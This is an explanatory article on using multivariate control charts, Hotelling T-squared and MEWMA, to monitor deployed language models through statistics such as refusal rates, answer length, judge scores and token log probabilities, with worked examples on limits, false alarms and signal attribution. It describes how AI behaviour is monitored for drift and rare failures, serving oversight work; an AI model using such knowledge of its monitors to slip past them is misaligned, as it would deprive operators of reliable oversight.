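# Multivariate control charts for monitoring deployed AI models: Hotelling T-squared, MEWMA and rare failures

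## What is a control chart, and what would it watch in a deployed model?

A control chart plots a statistic over time against limits set from a period when the process behaved normally. A point outside the limits signals that someone should look for a cause. Factories have used these charts for a century to monitor weights, dimensions and defect rates. The charts can also monitor a deployed AI model that answers many requests a day, because it too produces numbers that vary from day to day, such as the share of requests it refuses. In both settings, the hard part is deciding how much variation is normal.

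### Ordinary and special variation

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the control chart in a one-page memo in 1924. He set out the full theory in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931), where he asked the reader to write the letter *a* repeatedly and try to make every copy the same. Nobody can, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies and the hand is never quite steady. Yet one person's letters stay within a certain range, and a reader can tell them from another person's. Shewhart concluded that even a controlled quality always varies. It counts as controlled when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary in future.

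Control charts rely on a distinction between two kinds of causes of variation. Chance causes are the many small, unknown influences that act all the time, while assignable causes are the ones an engineer can find and remove. Later writers call these common and special causes, and the variation they produce can also be called "ordinary" and "special".

In one of Shewhart's examples, inspectors recorded the fraction of defective pieces each month for two types of apparatus. For Type A, the average over a year was 1.09 per cent, with about 483 pieces inspected a month. If only chance causes the variation, a monthly fraction has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average fraction and n is the number inspected. For Type A this is 0.47 percentage points, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is 2.50 per cent, and the lower limit is zero. May (3.01 per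 cent) and October (2.80 per cent) fell outside the limits, and the manufacturer later found at least some of the causes. Type B's fraction in February was 3.03 per cent, slightly higher than Type A's in May, but it fell within Type B's limits. Inspectors checked only about 149 pieces of Type B a month, so its upper limit was higher, near 3.3 per cent.

A control chart signals that a process may have changed, but it does nothing to bring the process back to normal. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025) point this out in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* as the reason many statisticians now prefer the term "process monitoring" to the older "process control".

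### Phase I and Phase II

A control chart is used in two phases. In Phase I, the analyst examines past data, checks for outliers, decides which stretch represents normal behaviour, estimates the mean and spread of the statistic, and sets the limits. *How Generative AI models such as ChatGPT can be (Mis)Used in SPC* (2023) lists much the same steps as the accepted ones. In Phase II, the analyst judges each new point against those limits. A process is "in control" if it still follows its Phase I distribution, whether or not its behaviour is good, so a model that has given bad medical advice at a steady rate since launch counts as in control.

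Chang and Ghafariasl cite a standard guideline of 100 to 125 observations for Phase I. For a statistic that arrives once a day, that is more than three months of data.

Even then, the limits are estimates. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) stresses that a chart's textbook properties usually assume a known mean and spread, whereas real limits depend on the Phase I sample the analyst happened to collect, and any error in them affects how every later point is judged. As a rough example, with 100 independent, normally distributed observations, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 7 per cent. If the estimate is 10 per cent too low, which is not unusual, the nominal 3-sigma limits sit at 2.7 true standard deviations, and false alarms occur more than twice as often as planned.

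### False alarms against detection delay

The usual choice is the 3-sigma chart, with limits three standard deviations above and below the in-control mean. For a normal distribution, *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the chance of a point falling beyond each limit as 0.135 per cent, or 0.27 per cent in total. So about one point in 370 gives a signal even when nothing has changed.

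That figure is the chart's in-control average run length (ARL). The ARL is the expected time until a chart signals, and it should be long while the process is normal and short after a change. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, give the general rule that the ARL is 1/α if each point has probability α of a false alarm and the points are independent. Because the ARL is an average, false alarms can come earlier. With one point a day, a 3-sigma chart has about an 8 per cent chance of a false alarm in its first month, and half of such charts give one within 257 days.

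This assumes the points are independent. Without that assumption, Nguyen and Wang can guarantee only 1/(2α) + 1/2, or about 186 points for the 3-sigma chart. Daily figures from a language model are unlikely to be independent, since the effect of a news story or a school holiday on what people ask can last a week or more.

Wider limits mean fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, the time between a change and the signal. The table gives the expected number of points until a signal, including the point that signals, for independent normal data with a known mean and spread.

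| Limits | No change | Mean shifts by 1 standard deviation | By 2 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 22 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 sigma | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 sigma | about 15,800 | 741 | 44 | 6.3 |

A 3-sigma chart detects a large shift within a couple of points, but with daily data it takes about six weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Shewhart treated the choice of limits as a tradeoff between the expense of looking for trouble that does not exist and the harm from trouble that goes unnoticed. He wrote that three seemed from experience to be an acceptable economic value; probability theory does not single it out. An operator who fears a rare catastrophe more than a wasted investigation might well choose tighter limits.

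Adding rules can shorten the delay. For example, the chart can also signal when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such rules also cut the in-control ARL dramatically, and recommends charts that accumulate evidence from past points instead. These include the exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent points more weight, and CUSUM, which adds up evidence for a change.

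The figures in the table also depend on the data following a bell curve, which counts of rare events do not. NIST gives the example of a count that averages 0.8 per period. The upper 3-sigma limit is 3.48, so four or more events trigger a signal. Chance alone produces that many with probability 0.009, or about one false alarm every 110 periods, and every false alarm comes from a high count.

### What there is to chart

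An output statistic is a number computed from a model's outputs over some period. The easiest to collect come directly from the logs and include the refusal rate, the mean length of an answer, and the number of tool calls (requests the model makes to outside software such as a search engine or a code runner) per conversation. None of these measures quality, but they are worth charting because a change to the model will often shift at least one of them.

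Scores from a judge come closer to what an operator cares about. A judge is a classifier, model or person that grades outputs or marks whether they failed, and a chart can track the mean grade over a day like any other output statistic. Users also act as judges when they correct an answer or complain about it. But a judge's standards can drift while the model stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and may vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent, and for a given pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. A control chart on that share would eventually have signalled, and the special cause would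 have been a change in the voters.

Because the drift was common to all the models, Chen and colleagues estimated it from votes on other pairs and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An operator who wants to chart user verdicts would benefit from keeping an old, frozen model in the comparison.

A chart could also watch embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) put a fixed set of queries to a group of simulated agents at each time step, embedded the answers, and reduced the differences between time steps to a single coordinate. They plotted that coordinate on a Shewhart chart, and in the simplest version they took the mean and standard deviation from an initial window. Because the queries are fixed, a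 change in what users ask cannot move the chart, but the chart also cannot show anything that only real users' requests bring out.

Token probabilities may be the most sensitive signal. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the logarithms of these probabilities for the first token of each reply. As in Shewhart's experiment with the letter *a*, the results fluctuated slightly around an average. The ordinary causes of this variation include the other requests that the provider processes in the same batch and the chips that handle them. The method was cheap enough for Chauvin and colleagues to check 189 commercial endpoints every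 hour for more than four months. Outsiders cannot always use it, though, since only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned the probabilities.

### An alarm time on a stream of scores

All of these fit one formulation. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion article from June 2026, treats a deployed model as a process that unfolds over time. Each interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, and a scoring rule turns it into a number Z_t. Monitoring then means choosing an alarm time

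τ = the first t at which W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b.

Here W_t is a detection statistic computed from the scores so far, and b is a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare while the system stays in its reference state. In the simplest case, the distribution of the scores changes once, at an unknown time. A good τ rarely comes before that change and comes soon after it. Different charts use different W_t. In the 3-sigma chart, W_t is the distance of the latest score from the baseline mean, in standard deviations, and b is 3.

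Xie's article is useful to an operator for how broadly it defines the system to be monitored, though it proposes no new chart and reports no experiment. Drift may come from the prompts, the model, the retrieval system that fetches documents for it, its tools, the user feedback loop, or the refusal policy. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several specific changes: fine-tuning, quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision to save money), distillation into another model, a new system prompt, and further reinforcement learning. Some changes are mishaps. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the platform X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

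A jump in the refusal rate looks the same on a control chart whether the model has become more cautious or its users have started asking for more harmful things. Analysts have to investigate after the signal to find out which happened.

### A running example, and two meanings of "sparse"

Suppose a company runs a model that produces one million outputs a day. Each night the company computes 50 output statistics, such as the refusal rate, the mean length, the tool calls per conversation and several mean judge scores. Normally, one output in a million is a serious failure, such as a dangerous medical instruction. One day the rate rises to one in 100,000. The expected number of failures goes from one a day to ten, and the other 999,990 outputs are as good as before.

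"Sparse" could describe either a change that moves few of the charted statistics or a failure that appears in few outputs. If an update makes every answer 5 per cent longer and leaves the other 49 statistics where they were, the change is sparse even though it affects all million outputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in which the drift was concentrated in particular dimensions of behaviour and a single overall score would have missed it. A rare failure is a harmful or wrong output of a kind that makes up a very small share of the total, like the medical instruction above. It may leave all 50 statistics almost unchanged. Charting more statistics can help to catch a sparse change, but it doesn't help with a rare failure unless one of them happens to count that failure.

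The number of outputs also affects the limits. If the model produces a million outputs a day and refuses 2 per cent of requests, Shewhart's formula gives the daily refusal rate a standard deviation of only 0.014 percentage points, with 3-sigma limits at 1.96 and 2.04 per cent. Real traffic will not stay inside these limits. People ask different things on a Saturday than on a Tuesday, and if that moved the rate by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would fall far outside them. The company therefore has to set the limits from the day-to-day spread it observed in Phase I, and any change has to be detected against that larger spread.

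If 50 independent statistics each had their own 3-sigma chart, at least one chart would give a false alarm on about one day in eight. In practice the statistics are correlated. Refusals tend to be short, for example, so a day with many refusals also tends to have a low mean length. A multivariate chart replaces the 50 charts with one that accounts for these correlations. Hotelling's T-squared measures how far the day's whole set of statistics lies from its baseline mean, scaled by how the statistics normally vary together. The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) applies the same distance measure to a weighted average of recent days.

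## How does a Hotelling T-squared chart decide that something has changed?

A 3-sigma chart on a single statistic uses the z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the day's value and μ and σ are the baseline mean and standard deviation. It signals when z goes above 3 or below −3, which is the same as z² going above 9. The squared score is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, which can be written as z² = (x − μ)(1/σ²)(x − μ).

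Hotelling's T-squared extends this to several statistics at once. The day's p statistics form a list x, and their baseline means form a list μ. In place of the variance there is a covariance matrix Σ, a square table with the variance of each statistic on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The covariance measures how far two statistics rise and fall together. Dividing by the variance becomes multiplying by the inverse of this matrix:

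T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The raised T means the first list is a row and the last a column, so the result is one number. With one statistic, T² is z². With several uncorrelated statistics, it is the sum of their squared z-scores. When statistics are correlated, the inverse matrix gives less weight to deviations that normally occur together and more to those that normally don't. The chart needs only an upper limit, because a low T² means the day was close to the baseline.

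If the baseline is known exactly and the statistics are normally distributed, T² on an ordinary day follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of p squared independent z-scores. The limit that T² exceeds on 0.27 per cent of ordinary days is 9.0 for one statistic, 11.8 for two, 14.2 for three and 82.4 for fifty. A change in just one statistic therefore has to be larger to cause a signal when the chart includes many others.

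### Two statistics that normally move together

Take the refusal rate and the mean length of the company's model. Refusals are short, so suppose that the correlation ρ between the two statistics is −0.8. For a pair of statistics the formula reduces to

T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

On a day when refusals are two standard deviations above their mean and length is two below, T² = (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4. This is well under the limit of 11.8, and chance alone produces a value at least this high on about one day in nine.

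If both statistics are two standard deviations above their means, T² = (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40. Neither would signal on its own 3-sigma chart, but for normal data the combination has a probability of about two in a billion. More refusals should have lowered the mean length, but it rose. Perhaps the model now lectures at length when it refuses, or its other answers have become much longer. For a model with long refusals and a correlation of +0.8, the results would be reversed, with T² at 40 for a day at +2 and −2 and at 4.4 for a day at +2 and +2.

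### Bombsights

Harold Hotelling, an American statistician, introduced the statistic in 1931 as a version of Student's t-test for several variables. He first used it for quality control during the Second World War, to test samples of bombsights by dropping bombs from aircraft. His confidential 1944 report was published in 1947, and *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) credits that publication with establishing multivariate process control.

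Hotelling later explained why the statistic suited the problem in *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion*. Each bomb had a range error, along the aircraft's direction of flight, and a deflection error, to the side. The testers had to decide which combinations of the two should count as defective. Deflection errors were distinctly larger, because a crew can't easily correct a sideways error in the last few seconds, and there was some sign of a small correlation between the two errors. Normal bombs therefore scattered in an ellipse, so the obvious rule of rejecting every bomb outside a circle around the target didn't fit the pattern.

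Suppose the testers draw a circle and an ellipse that each contain 99 per cent of normal bombs. The ellipse covers less ground because it includes only the places where normal bombs fall most densely. Bombs from a faulty sight may land almost anywhere, so fewer of them will fall inside the ellipse than inside the circle and pass as normal.

The same reasoning applies to the company's two statistics. A T-squared limit of 11.8 marks out an ellipse with an area of about 22, in units of squared standard deviations. Two separate charts with the same overall false-alarm rate mark out a square with an area of about 40, which leaves much more room for an abnormal day to pass as normal. Hotelling cautioned that the ellipse is not better for every kind of abnormality. Someone who knows exactly how a defect changes the results may find a better region.

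Hotelling also charted batches of bombs, using one measure for how far a batch's average point of impact was from the target and another for how widely the bombs scattered around that average. The company could do the same with each day's 24 hourly sets of statistics, charting the day's average and the scatter of the hours around it separately. The scatter chart might reveal an update that makes the model erratic without moving any daily mean.

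### The cost of estimating the baseline

In practice the company has to estimate both μ and Σ from Phase I. A T² computed from these estimates varies more than a chi-square distribution allows. PRIMER-e's *Classical multivariate control chart*, a manual page from a maker of statistical software for ecologists, gives the limit for m baseline observations as

p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p)) × F.

Here F is the value that a draw from an F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom exceeds with the chosen false-alarm probability. The F distribution describes ratios of two estimated variances, so it allows for error in the scaling as well as in the day's values. Each day counts as one observation, even though it summarises a million outputs.

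For two statistics and 100 baseline days, the limit rises only from 11.8 to 12.8, but for 50 statistics it rises much more. The table gives approximate figures for a target false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent.

| Baseline days | F-based limit | Share of normal days that signal if the company uses the chi-square limit of 82.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 223 | 75% |
| 250 | 112 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 88 | 0.8% |
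| Known baseline | 82.4 | 0.27% |

With 100 days of data, about the usual guideline for a single statistic, a chart with the wrong limit would signal on three out of four normal days because the covariance matrix is so large. As Bersimis and colleagues note, the matrix for p statistics holds p(p + 1)/2 separate quantities. For 50 statistics, that is 1,275 (50 variances and 1,225 covariances). When the company estimates this many quantities from 100 days, some combinations of statistics will by chance appear much steadier than they are. Using the inverse matrix means dividing by their underestimated variances, which makes ordinary days look extreme.

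The chi-square limit may be unsafe even with a fairly long baseline. Hotelling used it for his wartime charts of batch accuracy because he had not yet worked out the exact distribution. He later found an appreciable error in the control lines, although his baseline had 256 degrees of freedom and only two variables. Chang and Ghafariasl mention reducing the data needed by assuming that the covariances are all equal or follow some other simple structure.

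The F-based limit gives the intended false-alarm rate only as an average over all the Phase I samples that the company might have collected. The company has only one such sample, so its chart may signal too often or too rarely. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves, for a different multivariate chart, that once the Phase I data are fixed, the chart has its own false-alarm probability, and its in-control ARL is one divided by that probability.

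*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* adds that early false alarms can become more likely even when the average run length rises. Suppose half of the possible charts have a daily false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent and the other half 0.5 per cent. Their ARLs are 1,000 and 200 days. The average of 600 days is longer than the nominal 370, but the average chance of a false alarm in the first month is also higher, at 8.5 per cent compared with 7.8 per cent for the nominal chart. The review therefore suggests a stricter criterion, which sets a minimum acceptable in-control ARL and limits the share of possible Phase I samples that would lead to a chart below it.

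The limits also depend on the data being normally distributed. *Common Multivariate Control Charts*, a tutorial with simulated examples, warns that the chart usually performs poorly under severe departures from normality, though it tolerates mild ones. The company could instead set its limit from the T² values of past ordinary days, but a value exceeded only once in 370 days is hard to estimate without several years of records.

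### Overlapping statistics

Some sets of statistics make the covariance matrix impossible to invert. If the company charts both the share of requests refused and the share answered, the second adds no information because the two always add up to one. The matrix also can't be inverted whenever there are more statistics than baseline days.

Near-duplicates are more dangerous because the calculation still runs. Suppose the company charts mean length in words and mean length in tokens, with a correlation of 0.999. A day on which one is a tenth of a standard deviation above its mean and the other a tenth below gives T² = 20, far over the limit of 11.8. A few more requests in German, whose long words take more tokens, might cause this. The signal would be statistically correct, but few operators would want an alert for such a small change.

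The simplest remedy is to drop one of the two. Another is shrinkage, which PRIMER-e recommends when the baseline is short. The analyst replaces the estimated matrix S with a weighted average of S and a simpler matrix, which pulls the variances towards their median and sets all the covariances to zero. This raises the variances that are too small and makes the matrix invertible. It also removes some real correlation along with the noise. The F-based limit no longer applies exactly, so the analyst needs to find a new one by simulation.

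A third option is principal component analysis, which replaces the statistics with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by how much they vary. The analyst then charts only the first few, which can miss a large change. In the example of refusals and length, the first component is the usual pattern of more refusals and shorter outputs, with a variance of 1.8. The second is the unusual pattern in which both rise together, with a variance of 0.2. The day that scored 40 lies entirely along the second component, so a chart of the first alone would give it a score of zero. For this reason, Bersimis and colleagues describe a separate chart for the residual, the part of each observation that the retained components leave out.

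### Incidents hidden in the baseline

Hotelling advised testers to remove any bombs known to be defective from the baseline sample, but a company may not know which of its past days were defective. Suppose an unnoticed fault pushed one statistic six standard deviations above normal on 10 of the 100 baseline days. The estimated standard deviation would roughly double and the mean would rise. If the fault came back, that statistic would have a z-score of only 2.6, and its chart would not signal.

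The company can look for such days by computing T² for each day in the baseline. This requires another limit, based on a beta distribution, because each day helped to set the mean and covariance it is compared with. With m baseline days, no day's T² can exceed (m − 1)²/m, or about 98 for 100 days, however bad the day was. A group of bad days can also inflate the covariance, which lowers their T² values and makes them harder to detect. Robust estimators reduce this problem by giving little or no weight to observations far from most of the data. Bersimis and colleagues cite a T-squared chart built on these estimators, and *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) combines robust estimation with a breakdown of each outlier's score by variable.

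Cleaning the baseline can also remove normal days. At a false alarm rate of 0.27 per cent a day, 100 normal days have nearly a one in four chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the company deletes every high-scoring day without first finding a cause, the baseline will end up too narrow.

### When each day resembles the one before

All of these limits assume that successive observations are independent. In *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart*, Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (January 2025) examined what happens when observations are dependent. They charted the means of samples of 3, 7 or 15 consecutive observations of two or three statistics. Each observation's deviation from the mean was a fraction (0, 0.3 or 0.7) of the previous one's, plus fresh noise. In some settings, each statistic also depended on the previous values of the others. They assumed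 that successive samples were independent and that Phase I had supplied the true parameters.

For two statistics, they set the limit at 11.827, which gives an in-control ARL of 370 if the observations are independent. When they applied this chart to dependent data, the ARL fell dramatically as the dependence grew. Their formula for the variance of a sample mean shows how this would affect a company that charts weekly means and plans for one false alarm every 370 weeks on average. Suppose both statistics keep the same fraction of the previous day's deviation and do not affect each other. If the fraction is 0.3, a weekly mean has 1.7 times the variance it would have with independent days, and the chart gives a false alarm about every 34 weeks. If it is 0.7, the variance is 3.6 times as large and false alarms come about every five weeks.

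Charting single days avoids this error, provided the baseline captures their full spread. But false alarms will tend to come in runs, and a baseline of correlated days gives less information than its length suggests. If 0.7 of each day's deviation carries over to the next, 100 days give about as much information on the mean as 18 independent days.

Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues compared two ways of handling dependence between successive observations. The first computes T² from the original observations, with a covariance matrix that accounts for the dependence. The second forecasts each observation from the previous one and charts the forecast errors, or residuals. They set both charts to an in-control ARL of 370. In one of the harder cases, each of two statistics kept 0.7 of its previous deviation, the correlation between their noise terms was 0.9, and both means shifted by one standard deviation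 of the noise. With three observations per sample, the first chart took an average of 95.4 samples to detect the shift, and the residual chart took 227.9. The first chart signalled earlier in 67.7 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs and the residual chart in 27.4 per cent, with ties in the rest. With 15 observations per sample, the gap narrowed to 33.8 samples against 49.4.

The residual chart does worse because the forecast adapts to the change. Once the mean has shifted, the previous observation has shifted too, so the forecast moves in the same direction and the residual contains only part of the shift.

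It is less clear how far the result carries over to 50 statistics. A model in which each statistic can depend on the previous day's values of all 50 has 2,500 coefficients, in addition to the covariance matrix, and a few months of daily data are not enough to estimate them. Chang and Ghafariasl describe a cruder remedy, which is to keep only one observation in ten. This weakens the dependence but makes the chart take ten times as long to react.

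### Tracing a signal to its causes

A signal on a T-squared chart means that 50 numbers, taken together, are unusual. The 50 separate charts may not show which numbers caused the signal. In the example with two statistics, where T² was 40, both were within their own limits.

In 1995 Mason, Tracy and Young showed how to split T² into independent parts that indicate the source of a signal. For the company's two statistics, the first part measures the refusal rate alone, which was two standard deviations above its mean and contributes 2² = 4. The second part measures the mean length given the refusal rate. With a correlation of −0.8, this refusal rate predicts a length 1.6 standard deviations below average, and the standard deviation around that prediction is 0.6 times the original. The actual length was 2 standard deviations above average, or 3.6 above the prediction. That is six of the smaller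 standard deviations, so the second part contributes 6² = 36. The two parts add up to the T² of 40.

With a known baseline, each part has its own limit of 9. The refusal rate is well below its limit but the conditional part is above it, so the relationship between the two statistics has changed. A good first step is to read some refusals and check whether they have become longer.

The split depends on the order in which the analyst takes the statistics. For this pair both orders give 4 and 36, but 50 statistics can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways. Bersimis and colleagues call this the method's main drawback, though they rate the method the most promising of those they review and cite a scheme that greatly reduces the computation. In practice, an analyst can start by computing just 100 parts: each statistic on its own, and each one given the other 49. A large value on its own suggests that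 the statistic has shifted, while a large conditional value suggests that its relationship with the others has changed.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, avoid the choice of order altogether. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the same quantity as T², and the Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. To find one statistic's contribution, they measure how much the distance changes when that statistic moves from its baseline mean to its actual value. They average this over every possible subset of the other statistics that could already have moved. The contributions always add up to T². There are 2⁴⁹ subsets for each of 50 statistics, but the average simplifies to

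contribution of statistic j = (xⱼ − μⱼ) × Σₖ ωⱼₖ(xₖ − μₖ),

where Σₖ means a sum over all the statistics and ωⱼₖ is an entry of the inverse covariance matrix. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) points out that this reduces the cost from exponential to linear.

On the day that scored 40, refusals and length each contribute 20, but this equal split doesn't show that neither was unusual on its own. Contributions can also be negative. If refusals are three standard deviations above their mean and length is one below, T² is 14.4, of which refusals contribute 18.3 and length −3.9. Outputs are expected to be shorter when refusals rise, so the lower length makes the day look less unusual.

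Errors in the baseline affect both methods. To judge one statistic given the other 49, the analyst in effect fits a regression with 50 coefficients. With 100 baseline days, that regression will fit the past much better than it predicts the next day. This makes the ranking of suspect statistics quite unstable, so it is wiser to investigate the top several than to trust the first.

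## What does MEWMA gain on slow drift, and what does it lose on an isolated event?

A T-squared chart tests each day separately. If the company's refusal rate settles one standard deviation above its old mean, the twentieth such day counts no more than the first, although twenty in a row are far less likely to be chance. A MEWMA chart measures how far a weighted average of recent days has moved. *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Lowry, Woodall and colleagues, 1992) introduced it as an extension of a 1959 chart for a single statistic.

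### From the day's statistics to the charted value

Each day the analyst updates the average Z:

Z_t = λ(x_t − μ) + (1 − λ)Z_{t−1}, starting from Z_0 = 0.

Here x_t and μ are the day's statistics and their baseline means, as in T-squared, and λ is the smoothing constant, between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.1, today's deviation has a weight of 10 per cent, yesterday's 9 per cent and the previous day's 8.1 per cent. About half the total weight falls on the last seven days. At λ = 1, the average contains only today's deviation, and the chart is a T-squared chart.

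An average varies less than a single day does, so the analyst also needs its covariance matrix. If the days are independent and each has covariance Σ, this is

Cov(Z_t) = λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] × Σ.

When λ is 0.1, the fraction λ/(2 − λ) is 1/19, so the average's long-run variance is one nineteenth of a single day's variance. The term in square brackets accounts for the start-up period, when the average contains few days. It rises from 0.19 on day 1 and passes 0.99 on day 22.

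The charted value is the squared distance of the average from zero, scaled by this covariance:

T²_t = Z_tᵀ Cov(Z_t)⁻¹ Z_t.

The chart signals when T²_t exceeds a limit h.

Many analysts leave out the start-up term and use the long-run covariance from the first day. This overstates the early noise, so the chart is slow to signal a fault present from the start, as in a newly released model. With the exact covariance, the first day's value equals the T-squared value. For a single statistic, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) describes another remedy, which is to run two averages, starting one partway towards the upper limit and the other partway towards the lower. In the paper's example of a process that was off target from the start, this chart signalled at the third observation and the ordinary one at the sixth.

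### Where the limit comes from

The chi-square limits of the T-squared chart don't carry over to MEWMA, because successive averages share most of their data. When one is high, the next is usually high too, so crossings of the limit come in clusters with long gaps between them. For two statistics and λ = 0.1, *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (Knoth, 2018) gives a limit of 8.64 for an in-control ARL of 200. A single average has about a 1 in 75 chance of exceeding that limit, yet the first false alarm takes 200 days on average. The T-squared chart needs a limit of 10.6 for the same ARL.

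Analysts can find the limit h by simulation or by solving an equation for the ARL numerically. Knoth's R function *mewma.crit* solves the equation, given λ, the number of statistics and the desired ARL. For three statistics and an ARL of 1,000, h is 15.82 at λ = 0.25 and 13.60 at λ = 0.05.

These limits assume that days are independent and normally distributed. With λ = 0.1, the weighted average then has one nineteenth of a single day's variance. That rises to about one eleventh if 0.3 of each day's deviation carries over to the next, and to almost a quarter if 0.7 does. *Common Multivariate Control Charts* calls MEWMA fairly robust to dependence, but with a carryover of 0.7, a chart using the textbook limit would give far too many false alarms.

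The block bootstrap sets the control limit for dependent data. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) randomly draws blocks of consecutive days from the Phase I record and joins them into artificial histories, which preserves the dependence within each block. It runs the chart on 100,000 of these histories and adjusts the limit until the average run length matches the target. *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (Neumann, Mendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for hourly readings from six strain sensors on a bridge in Hamburg. Its limits at λ = 0.2 ranged from 125 to 176, depending on the temperature correction, whereas the limit for six independent normal statistics would have been below 23.

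### Why the same average strengthens drift and weakens spikes

If δ is the list of changes in the means, the size of the shift is d, where d² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. With a single statistic, d is the number of standard deviations by which its mean shifts. Lowry and colleagues showed that the ARL of a MEWMA chart, like that of a T-squared chart, depends on the means and covariances only through d. In the example of refusals and length, with a correlation of −0.8, d is 1.6 if both rise by half a standard deviation, but only 0.5 if refusals rise by half a standard deviation and length falls by the same amount.

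Suppose the means shift by δ and stay there. The expected average approaches δ, while its variance is only λ/(2 − λ) of a day's. In the long run the squared size of the shift on the chart is therefore

d² × (2 − λ)/λ, or 19d² at λ = 0.1.

If the means shift for one day only, that day moves the average by λδ. The squared size on the chart is then

λ²d² × (2 − λ)/λ = λ(2 − λ)d², or 0.19d² at λ = 0.1.

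A T-squared chart gives d² in both cases. MEWMA gives 19d² for the sustained shift and about d²/5 for the spike. A smaller λ widens this gap because the ratio between the two MEWMA values is 1/λ².

The factor of 19 takes time to build up. For a sustained shift, the multiplier is 0.19 on the first day, 0.69 on the second, 1.4 on the third and 8.1 on the tenth. A MEWMA chart that has been running for a while is therefore less sensitive than T-squared for the first two days of any change.

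The next table follows two changes in a pair of statistics: a shift of size 2 that lasts five days and a spike of size 5 on a single day. The figures show only what each change contributes, without day-to-day noise. The limits are 10.6 for T-squared and 8.64 for MEWMA at λ = 0.1.

| Day | Five-day shift: T-squared | Five-day shift: MEWMA | One-day spike: T-squared | One-day spike: MEWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
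| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | **25** | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.6 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4 | **9.0** | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | **12.7** | 0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0 | **10.3** | 0 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 8.4 | 0 | 1.3 |

MEWMA crosses its limit on the fourth day of the shift, while T-squared stays below its limit throughout the shift. MEWMA is still over the limit on day 6, after the shift has ended, so an analyst who looks only at that day's outputs will find nothing wrong. The spike easily crosses the T-squared limit but raises the MEWMA statistic to little more than half its limit.

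With noise, either chart can catch or miss either change. The T-squared chart has about a 54 per cent chance of signalling at least once during the five-day shift, because noise sometimes pushes a day's value over the limit. MEWMA has about a 78 per cent chance of being over its limit on the fifth day alone. On the day of the spike, the chance of a signal is about 97 per cent for T-squared and about 29 per cent for MEWMA.

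*Common Multivariate Control Charts* shows the same pattern in simulated data with three statistics and λ = 0.1. T-squared detected all five isolated jumps of three standard deviations in all three means. MEWMA missed some of them, and it detected the jump at observation 138 only because another had occurred at 135. The data also contained two shifts of two standard deviations in all three means, each lasting three observations. MEWMA detected the first and missed the second.

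### Average run lengths for small and large shifts

Five days is short for a drift, and MEWMA has a larger advantage when the change is smaller and lasts longer. The table compares the two charts at an in-control ARL of 200. The MEWMA figures come from Knoth, for λ = 0.1 and an average that starts at zero. The T-squared figures for a shift of size 1 also come from Knoth, and the other T-squared figures follow from the chi-square distribution.

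| Size of sustained shift | Two statistics: T-squared | Two statistics: MEWMA | Ten statistics: T-squared | Ten statistics: MEWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 116 | 28 | 161 | 49 |
| 1 | 42 | 10 | 93 | 16 |
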